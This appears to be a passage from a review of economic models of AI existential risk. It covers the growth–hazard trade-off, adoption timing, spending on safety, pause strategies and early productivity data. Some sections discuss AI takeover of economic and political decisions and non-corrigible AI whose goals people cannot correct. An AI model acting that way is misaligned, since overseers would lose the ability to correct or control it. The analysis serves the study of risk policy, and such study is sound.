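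As in Stokey's model of pollution, the planner gives up nothing while people are poor, so x is 1 and the hazard rises along with technology. Later, the planner chooses x so that a small proportional rise in consumption adds as much well-being as it destroys by raising the hazard:

C^(1−γ) = β·δ·V, which means δ = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

V is the expected value of humanity's future. What happens to the hazard in the long run depends on the risk aversion coefficient γ:

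- If γ is above 1, the top of the fraction shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while V approaches a ceiling. The hazard falls exponentially, and humanity has a chance of surviving for ever.
- If γ equals 1, the top stays constant and V rises by a steady amount each year. The hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and extinction is certain.
- If γ is below 1, the top and V grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level and extinction is again certain.

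Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop. Aschenbrenner proposed the idea in a 2019 draft.

In their simulation, potential consumption grows by 2% a year and γ is 1.5. Year 1 represents 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible, and year 75 represents the present, when the hazard is about 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance, from today, of surviving forever is about 65%.

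With α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard declines slowly after its peak, eventually by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine tenths of the remaining risk therefore comes after the peak. Safety also slows consumption growth, eventually to 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%. After a century at these rates, people consume only about 30% of what they would have consumed with 2% growth.

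Jumping ten years ahead in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Permanently doubling the growth rate would halve the time spent at every later level of technology, which alone would raise the chance of survival from 65% to 81%. The planner would also become more cautious immediately, because a future with faster growth is worth more, so the chance of survival would be at least 81%.

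Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimistic result depends on the condition on γ, which is a serious weakness. They choose 1.5 as a central estimate from the macroeconomic literature, but the studies of income and the value of life that Lashkari cites suggest that γ is between about 0.3 and 0.8. In that range, growth can shorten humanity's expected lifespan. With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other values, the hazard settles at 0.5% a year, which gives humanity about 200 more years on average. If growth stopped at today's hazard of 0.1%, the average would be 1,000 years.

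### When each new experiment is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, the danger of living with a technology, from transition risk, the danger of developing it. A nuclear arsenal creates state risk every year it exists, whereas switching on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict creates transition risk once.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI companies. In Gan's model, a company that takes longer to reach a given capability is exposed to the risk from its existing models for more months, but takes the same risk from developing new ones. During a pause, the risk from development stops but the risk from existing models continues.

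To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to the hazard:

δ = δ̄·A^α·Ȧ^ζ·x^β.

The exponent ζ measures how much more dangerous it is to develop technologies at the same time than one after another. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time each step takes and multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. If x stays fixed, cumulative risk is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). It falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2. Jones's models of AI risk correspond to ζ = 1, so in them cumulative risk depends on how far technology advances, not on how fast.

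A planner who responds to the danger can change these results. When the hazard is higher, cutting x saves more lives for the same sacrifice. Once the planner has begun to restrict consumption, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1).

When β is 2 and γ is 1.5, the limit is 5. With these values, if ζ is 2, briefly doubling the speed of progress would lower the risk of that stretch by about a third instead of doubling it, leaving aside any change in how much the planner values the future.

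This result generously assumes that one safety measure protects against all experiments under way at the time. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works like that, since one programme can detect an outbreak from any laboratory, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their treatment of transition risk is not thorough and that other plausible models would probably give different answers.

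In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimises total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers risk. In a passage that the business commentary 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from this version, they add that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

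Suppose, with made-up numbers, that existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year. New experiments add a further 0.025% a year when technology grows by 2%, and this added hazard rises with the square of the growth rate.

| Growth of technology | Time to double | Chance of catastrophe per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 7.1% |
| 2% | 35 years | 4.2% |
| 4% | 17 years | 3.4% |
| 8% | 9 years | 4.2% |
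| 30% | 2.3 years | 12.4% |

The safest growth rate is 4%. It would be 2% if experiments were four times as dangerous, and zero if existing technology were perfectly safe. An argument for growing faster than 2% therefore does not necessarily justify growing at 30%. Nobody has measured how the danger of AI development changes with its speed, so it is unclear whether growth in an AI boom would be above or below the safest rate.

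### What if safety does not keep up?

The result for state risk assumes that everything speeds up together, including protections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which only the dangerous technology, A, speeds up. The hazard is A·x, and x falls over time as (1+t)^(−2) because safety policies and tools improve at a rate that doesn't depend on A. If A grows as (1+t)^k, cumulative risk is finite when k is below 1 but becomes infinite if an acceleration raises k above 1.

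Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year. With k at 0.5, the chance of a catastrophe is 1.8% over the first century and 2% over all time. With k at 1.5, the chance is 17% over the first century, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. This may well be the more realistic case for AI, since companies can speed up AI without speeding up the institutions that have to control it. Similarly, in Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up through research, so when companies use a delay for safety research, they lower the hazard of every later AI model.

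Slow policy causes the same problem. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and rises in step with technology, and governments do nothing about it for 20 years. The chance of a catastrophe during the delay is 2.4% if technology grows by 2% a year, about 6% at 10% growth, and 74% at 30%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting enough. At the growth rates some economists expect from AI, an ordinary political delay could meet that condition.

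According to *Summary*, a digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's argument, he considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best case for believing that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". But he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If so, a society that gave up consumption would not necessarily become safer.

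Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to this criticism. It does meet the objection as Thorstad stated it, because its hazard rises with technology even if x stays the same. But it still assumes that people can neutralise the hazard from any technology by giving up enough consumption. If knowledge that nobody could unlearn carried a hazard of just 0.01% a year that no sacrifice could reduce, humanity would have no chance of surviving for ever.

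Carl Shulman questions whether wealth makes countries cautious. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the early draft, he argues that fear of conquest can lead countries to develop dangerous technology no matter how much they consume. Unlike a planner who acts for the whole world, governments and AI companies have rivals, and greater wealth gives them more to spend on competing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research that finds current policy on existential risk far from optimal, so this objection already applies today.

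### When nobody offsets the danger

Growiec and Prettner study what happens after humans have lost control of policy. An AI that can do all human work arrives with probability p₁, and it takes over the main economic and political decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change. The probability of extinction, or of a permanent loss of human control that they count as equally final, is

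p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄.

If each step has a probability of 50%, the total probability is about 19%. Two thirds of that comes from AI with bad goals from the start, and one third from AI that serves people well at first.

In the second case, danger can build up as a side effect of growth. The AI might maximise human consumption without recognising that the growth it produces makes war, pollution or a loss of human purpose more likely. Growiec and Prettner start from the hazard function in Aschenbrenner's earlier work:

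m = m̄·C^ε·H^(−β),

where H stands for goods that improve safety. People who saw the danger would produce more of them. An AI whose goals were fixed before anyone noticed the danger might produce none, and the H term then drops out. (If the AI is corrigible, Growiec and Prettner expect the hazard to rise and then fall, as it does under a human planner.)

For their calculations, they use two milder functions:

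m = ε·log C, and m = m̄·(1 − e^(−ζ(C−1))).

In the first case, steady growth raises the hazard by the same amount every year. In the second, the hazard rises towards a ceiling, m̄, and ζ determines how fast (this ζ is unrelated to the exponent for experiments).

Suppose consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g. With the first function, the hazard after t years is εgt, cumulative risk is εgt²/2, and the probability of survival is e^(−εgt²/2). Adding up that probability over all future years gives humanity's expected survival time:

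√(π/(2εg)).

With ε at 0.001 and growth of 30% a year, the expected time is 72 years. Quartering the growth rate doubles the expected time to 145 years. The formula assumes that people start at the level of consumption where life is only just worth living, so the hazard starts at zero. If they start at 16 times that level, the hazard starts above zero, and the expected time at 30% growth is 64 years.

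Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning also implies that extinction is certain if the hazard keeps rising forever. To see how much depends on policy, one can take their hazard function and simulation values, start from today's hazard of 0.1%, and fix x at 1 permanently, as if nobody were willing or able to offset the hazard.

| Growth of technology | Best policy: chance of surviving for ever | No policy: time until extinction is as likely as not |
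|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65% | 135 years |
| 4% | at least 81% | 84 years |
| 10% | at least 92% | 43 years |
| 30% | at least 97% | 18 years |

Faster growth lowers risk in one column and raises it in the other, although the technology is the same in both. The figures for the best policy are very optimistic at high growth rates because they leave out transition risk and assume that safety measures take effect immediately. They still show why an AI takeover matters so much to Growiec and Prettner, since it could remove the people who would otherwise have set the policy.

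### How much risk the planner tolerates

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much danger a planner would accept in exchange for AI-driven growth. The alternative is an economy without a takeover, which grows by 1.75% a year and has no extinction risk from AI. With a discount rate of 3% and AI-driven growth of 30%, they find the following limits:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
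| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Highest acceptable ceiling on the yearly hazard | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |

(One sentence in the paper misprints 0.28% as 0.0028%, but the results table and later discussion give the correct figure.) If the hazard rises indefinitely with the logarithm of consumption, they report that a planner with γ at 1.5 would never accept it. They consider 1.5 realistic, so they are reluctant to develop such an AI because of these low limits.

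The drop from 45% to 0.28% is far larger than in Jones's models, where the acceptable risk at γ = 2 is still about 5% for growth of 10%. Most of the difference arises because the two calibrations use different values for being alive.

With γ at 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's utility function is

u(C) = 2·(1 − 1/√C).

It equals zero at C = 1, the level at which being alive is no better than being dead, and can never exceed 2. If consumption starts at C and grows at rate g, total welfare at a 3% discount rate is

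W(g) = 2·(1/0.03 − (1/√C)/(0.03 + g/2)).

The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 1 − W(1.75%)/W(30%). For this to equal 0.28%, √C must be about 217, so starting consumption must be about 47,000. Growiec and Prettner describe starting consumption as today's level without giving a number, but their results for γ = 1 and γ = 2 imply the same figure. Welfare is then 66.43 without the AI and 66.62 with it. People already have more than 99.5% of the greatest well-being that consumption could give them, so even much faster growth is worth almost no risk.

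The value of a year of life in this case is

v(C) = 2·(√C − 1).

With C at 47,000, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with about six in Jones's calibration. Matching Jones's figure requires a C of 16. Welfare is then 53.8 without the AI and 63.9 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 53.8/63.9, or about 16%. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a year of life is worth four years of consumption, which would raise the limit to 21%.

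The figure of 47,000 looks very hard to defend when converted to dollars. At Jones's average consumption of $40,000 a year, it implies that the threshold above which life is worth living is 85 cents a year, and that a year of life is worth about $17 million. A starting value of 16 puts the threshold at $2,500 a year and the value of a year of life at $240,000. Growiec and Prettner suggest reading C = 1 as a minimum for subsistence, but 85 cents a year is too little to live on.

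The other limits change by similarly large amounts. Keeping γ at 1.5, the discount rate at 3% and AI-driven growth at 30%:

| | Year of life worth 430 years of consumption | Year of life worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 0.28% | 16% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | 196 years | 63 years |
| Highest acceptable constant hazard | 0.008% a year | 0.5% a year |
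| Shortest acceptable expected survival when the hazard keeps rising | 1,100 years | 94 years |

The last row uses the hazard ε·log C. In Growiec and Prettner's calibration, the planner accepts a rising hazard only if ε is below about 0.000004, which is so close to zero that they treat the planner as never accepting one. With Jones's value of life, the limit is about 0.0005, over a hundred times higher.

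Risk aversion still matters after this correction, but much less. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption at every value of γ, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 59% at γ = 1, 16% at γ = 1.5 and 7.8% at γ = 2. If the risk from AI is 10%, a planner with γ = 1.5 would accept it under Jones's value of life but reject it under Growiec and Prettner's. A planner with γ = 2 would reject it under either.

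The high value of life here follows from the choice of units for consumption. It rises from about 11 years of consumption to 47,000 as γ goes from 1 to 2, and no view about how bad extinction is would imply that pattern. One could defend a very high value on the ground that extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, but that is a moral judgement about future generations, and the model should include it as an explicit assumption.

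Dangers that exist without AI also affect the comparison, though a constant background hazard barely changes Growiec and Prettner's results unless AI alters it. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and a well-behaved AI would remove it completely. The highest acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 then rises from 16% to 19% with Jones's value of life, and from 0.28% to 3.5% with Growiec and Prettner's. The second increase is proportionally much larger because a planner who values survival more also gains more from ending an existing danger. Growiec and Prettner doubt that AI would reduce the background hazard on balance, since it might help people design pathogens as well as vaccines. They also think the risk from an AI nobody can correct is several orders of magnitude larger than any background risk it could remove.

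## How fast should AI be adopted, and how much should be spent on safety?

Besides accepting or rejecting a dangerous AI, a society can let a few sectors use it first, slow its development, or pay for research that makes it safer. Each of these options means giving something up now, and whether it is worthwhile depends largely on what the extra time or money achieves.

### Waiting to see whether AI is dangerous

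In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting buys information, because each year without a disaster makes the new technology look safer. In the simplest version, a sector should switch to it when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's outputs with the new and old technologies, and they grow at rates g_N and g_O. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology can cause a disaster, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if it can, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back afterwards. The bracket is the loss to a sector that cannot switch back. It gives up the old technology's output forever and suffers yearly damage of D times its new output, discounted at rate ρ.

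If every sector could switch back (η = 0), the right side would be zero, and every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive. Delaying adoption beyond that point is therefore optimal in this model only because adoption can be irreversible.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the best path with an old technology that grows by 2% a year and a new one that starts out equally productive. They put the initial probability of danger at 20%, and λ at 5% a year. Half of the sectors cannot switch back, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and the discount rate is 4%. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

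| Years without a disaster | Probability that the technology is dangerous | New technology grows by 2.6% | New technology grows by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

No sector should adopt the slower-growing technology for the first 18 years, because the gain is still small and the danger is still quite likely. Adoption then speeds up. Each time the probability of danger halves, the net damage that a sector can acceptably risk roughly doubles, so more new sectors should adopt than after the previous halving.

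Surprisingly, the faster technology should take almost 60 years to spread instead of 43, even though it is more valuable (last column). Because damage grows with the technology, a sector trapped with the faster one loses 500 times its first year's net damage, compared with 71 times for the slower one. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little value, since most of the faster technology's value lies in the distant future.

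This result holds only if damages are larger than the technology's output. When they are smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The result also depends on growth being close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 6%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one, which reverses the result. Because the discount rate must exceed the growth rate, the model cannot describe growth of 10% or more unless people discount the future very heavily.

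### Why firms would move too fast

Firms in the model bear only part of the damage they cause. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a firm whose technology causes damage of 4 bears 2 of it, and a firm whose technology causes damage of 5 bears about 2.2. After 30 years, 92% of sectors would be using the slower-growing technology, although only 29% should. Even these firms are cautious, because each still bears damage at least as large as its output, while a firm that bore none would adopt immediately.

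A tax on use can correct this if it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores:

tax = μλη · (D − damage the firm bears)/(ρ − g_N) · Q_N.

For the firm that bears 2 out of 4, the tax on the slower technology starts at 71% of output, then falls to 30% after 20 years and 12% after 40. Meng's tax on reliance, by contrast, rises in calm periods. The tax on the faster technology would start at 500% of output, which amounts to a ban.

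Such taxes require a separate rate for every sector. One tax for all sectors can delay adoption, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. That is a problem when the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as Acemoglu and Lensman suggest may be true of disinformation on social media. They show that a government can improve on free adoption by letting low-damage sectors decide when to adopt and barring the others from adopting until a set date. Combining this rule with a tax works better than either alone.

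Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that no corrective tax achieves the best outcome if developers disagree with the regulator about the risk and the regulator cannot observe the developers' beliefs. They propose that the regulator first decide whether to release a system immediately or test it on a limited scale. After a test, the regulator would either release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

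### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes, which the economist Joshua Gans calls "lab learning". This assumption fits drugs and other products that people can test before sale. It fits less well when the harm comes from how millions of people change their behaviour, as with AI in schools or on social media. If people can discover the harm only through real use, they learn nothing about it by waiting.

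Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies this case with two periods. In a made-up example, full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI turns out to be dangerous, damage of 4. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would use AI only if the probability of danger were below 25%. If full use in the first period shows whether AI is dangerous and the planner can then stop, the limit rises to 39%. At a probability of 30%, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but has a 70% chance of finding out that AI is safe and gaining 0.9 in the second.

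Irreversibility weakens this argument for speed without removing it. If the planner can never reduce adoption, the best first-period adoption level is 53% when the probability of danger is 24%, and 45% when it is 27%. If the same planner could not learn about the danger, it would choose full adoption at 24% and none at 27%. Partial adoption reveals some of the danger while locking in only part of the economy. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention early trials in a few sectors as a possible extension of their model.

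A regulator rarely knows which kind of learning applies, and companies often know more than it does. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning at once and find that the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the point where it would stop scaling up if it ran the technology itself, and revises the cap as news arrives.

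The cap works because companies in the model gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than society does. If a company with those incentives and better information still stays below the cap, its caution benefits everyone else too. Of the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one that the regulator would never later want to replace with a clearly better one. However, the cap depends on the regulator's own estimate of benefits and harms, so a poor estimate would set it at the wrong level.

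Gradual adoption can make sense even if AI poses no hidden danger. In the model of *Too fast to adjust* (2026), instant adoption brings the gains forward but displaces a lot of work at once, and the economy can absorb only a limited amount at a time. Some slower speed is better than instant adoption if AI's contribution to growth is below a threshold, which equals the adjustment costs that the slower speed avoids divided by the technology gains it postpones. Faster growth therefore favors faster adoption in this model, the opposite of its effect in Acemoglu and Lensman's main case.

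### How much to spend on safety

Society can also pay to reduce the danger directly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost almost 4% of a year's GDP as people limited economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At the usual value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of GDP a year, but only a programme that removed the whole 1% risk would be worth that much.

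Gilson (2026) reports in a Stanford article about this work that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested that a tax on AI chips could pay for it. In his earlier work on growth and extinction, Jones asked how much risk to accept, but in this work he assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

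In Jones's model, extinction can happen once, after T years. Spending should rise until the last dollar is worth as much in lives saved as it would be as consumption. Without any spending, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of that. Spending as much as a full year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of the avoidable half. Jones finds that spending nothing is best if

ξ · T · WTP < 1,

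where WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the avoidable risk, measured in years of income. A life is worth about 180 years of consumption today. After ten years of ageing and discounting it is worth about 120, so WTP is 0.5% of 120, or 0.6. With ξ at one half and T at ten years, the left side is 3, well above 1. Jones's best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

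The answer depends heavily on ξ, which nobody has measured. Jones reports the results for the three middle rows below, and his formula gives the other two:

| Share of avoidable risk that one year's GDP would remove (ξ) | Best yearly spending | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% of GDP | 1.00% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| 99% | 6.9% | 0.52% |

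The best level of safety spending is highest when that spending is moderately effective. If it achieves very little, it isn't worth the money, and if it works extremely well, a modest amount removes most of the avoidable risk.

Jones then runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The risk varies from 0 to 2%, the avoidable share from 0 to 100%, ξ from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. If the risk is allowed to range up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

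These figures are too high because Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in periods of T years, so the model counts ten years of spending as one. In the main case, spending 15.8% of the average American's $56,000 annual consumption for ten years costs about $88,000 per person and lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. The rest of a life is worth about $7.5 million ten years from now, so that reduction is worth only about $25,000.

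With consistent units, T drops out of Jones's condition. The left side is then 0.3 in the main case, and the best spending is zero. Most of the simulations would also give zero, so the 8% average is not a reliable guide. If the risk is 10% instead of 1%, the best spending is again 15.8% of GDP, because the tenfold risk offsets counting the full cost. Jones also triples the value of survival to represent one future generation and gets 29.5% of GDP, but with the full cost the figure is about 2.7%.

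Very large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is nearer 10% than 1%. The AI researchers Jones cites put it at about 10% on average. At that level of risk, a planner who is unsure whether the money would do any good should still spend some. For example, one who thinks ξ is equally likely to be one half or zero should spend 8.3% of GDP.

Smaller safety programmes can be worthwhile even when the risk of extinction is much lower. A one-off cost of $560 per person, 1% of a year's consumption, is worth paying if it lowers that risk by more than 0.0075 percentage points. Under Jones's main assumptions, the spending would achieve a little under half of that reduction. But he assumes that risk falls smoothly as spending rises, with no unusually cheap and effective measures at the start. If such measures exist, they would be worth funding even at a 1% risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*,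 Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to future generations.

### Pacing development under a risk ceiling

Jones's model converts money into safety, but safety research also takes time, and the danger grows while researchers work. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The monthly hazard is

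[h(F) + k(F) · speed of progress] · e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, and S is safety knowledge. The function h is the monthly risk of having such a model (state risk), and k is the risk of each step to a stronger one (transition risk). Before knowing how productive safety research is, a regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling. It also promises that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

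The numbers are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, and Gan does not present them as estimates. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that a one-year pause at the start cuts this chance to 40%, and sets the productivity of safety research to match.

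The hazard must not exceed 0.049 a month. Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model would create a hazard about 57 times that high, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. This takes at least 17 months, even if all computing power is used for safety. The regulator's promises allow 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, 30 months is too short, and the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

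Gan proposes spending the first year on safety alone and then developing AI at the original pace. Because computing power keeps growing, the same capability research would need only 12.5% of the company's computing power after that year instead of 50%, leaving the rest for more safety research. Both promises can be kept under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains. Customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

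To see when a pause lowers total risk, let A be the cumulative risk still ahead, m the safety knowledge gained in a month, and w the monthly danger from existing models. A short pause lowers cumulative risk, per month of pausing, by about

m·A − w.

At the start, nearly all the risk is still to come and existing models are fairly safe, so a month's pause saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Near the end, existing models are very dangerous and less future risk remains. From about month 16, a pause with safety research at its usual level does more harm than good.

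Delaying a pause until better AI models can help with safety research may reduce the risk of catastrophe only slightly. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what people learn early becomes useless for later models, the best time to start a one-year pause is month nine. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

Slowing down can raise total risk if safety research achieves little. If it achieves nothing, cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. An early one-year pause lowers the chance by about five percentage points even when safety research achieves nothing, because computing power quadruples during the pause and the company later gets through the most dangerous stages faster.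 The benefit could disappear if very fast development is disproportionately dangerous.

A ceiling on monthly hazard can also increase the total risk. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, development has to slow enough to take 25 extra months, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% at full speed to about 82%. This comparison assumes that less productive research doesn't change the risk at full speed. If it raises that risk to 93.5%, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe to 88%. In either case, a monthly limit is a weak guarantee, since a hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months would still allow a 77% chance of catastrophe.

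### What a year of waiting buys

A year of delay has very different effects in the three main models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is dangerous from 20% to 19.2%. The technology itself is no safer, so waiting helps only because people can act on what they learn before more sectors are locked into using it. In Gan's model, a one-year pause with safety research at its usual level lowers every later hazard by 64%, even if nobody learns anything about how dangerous AI is. In Jones's model, a year without safety spending leaves the risk unchanged.

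The reason for a delay should therefore determine what people do during it. If they need information, they should run tests or limited trials. If they need better protection, someone has to pay for the research. In Gan's model, a pause that sends all computing power to customers produces safety knowledge at half the usual rate, while one that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety produces it at more than twice the usual rate. If a delay would improve neither information nor protection, it only postpones the benefits and, in Gan's model, can add to the danger.

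### A rival that keeps going

Gan's 12-month deadline stands in for a rival that the main model leaves out. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the rival as a follower country that starts six months behind and initially makes about four fifths of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months rather than six.

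While the follower races, a ceiling on the leader's monthly hazard lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up and has very capable AI of its own. Limits on research computing power spread the delay more evenly and so avoid much of this problem.

If both countries pause, neither gives up its position, but each is tempted to continue in secret. Monitoring can deter cheating as long as the other country has time to respond. That time shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause, a secret programme would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. In the paper's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Joint safety research extends this to 25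 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. Both are well short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States and China.

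## What do the data show so far?

Most of the values these models use for hazards, damages and safety returns are guesses. By late 2026 economists had data on three related matters: AI use and productivity, how banks that adopt AI have fared, and what investors seem to expect. Most of the data are American, and none cover more than a few years of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code.

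### AI use and measured productivity

The most direct figures on AI intensity come from a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives these results for people with jobs:

| | Late 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
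| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

By these figures, an hour of AI use saved about 23 minutes at the start of the period and 21 minutes at the end, so total time savings rose only because people used AI more.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming rely on workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them. They ask people who used AI in the past week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. Nobody checks these estimates against the workers' output, and the survey can miss AI that runs with no worker involved.

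Saved time raises productivity only if people use it to produce more. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) converts users' reported savings of 5.4% of their hours into a productivity gain of 1.1% for the whole workforce. According to Quality Digest, the three economists later estimated that saving 1.6% of all work hours could raise productivity by up to 1.3%. At the same ratio, saving 2.2% would raise it by about 1.8%. This is a level effect, so it adds to growth only while the savings keep rising. The increase in savings since late 2024 is worth at most about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

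A gain of that size is hard to find in official statistics. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the historical growth rate of 2% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026 and expect larger effects later. But after a large upward revision to the national data in March 2026, the blogger aleximas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the data were beginning to show gains from AI.

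Part of the disagreement is about which productivity measure to use. Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment, even if technology stands still. If capital earns a third of income, a 3% rise in capital per hour raises output per hour by about 1%. Total factor productivity removes this effect and is the closest statistic to A, the technology term in the growth models. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to sort the past 70 years into periods of high and low growth. At the end of 2025, the probability of being in a high-growth period was 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on total factor productivity. So far the gains seem to have come more from investment than from better technology.

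The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, just before a long productivity boom. When the San Francisco economists cut off their data at 1997, their model gave the boom a much lower probability than it does when later data are included. A low probability today is therefore weak evidence against a boom that has only just begun.

Comparisons between industries suggest a somewhat larger role for AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that industries where more firms use AI had faster productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025. In the Kansas City Fed (2026) charts, AI use accounts for 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry added to the national pickup. A few industries produced most of the gains. The comparison cannot show that AI caused any of these gains, because industries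 that were already improving quickly may also adopt new tools first.

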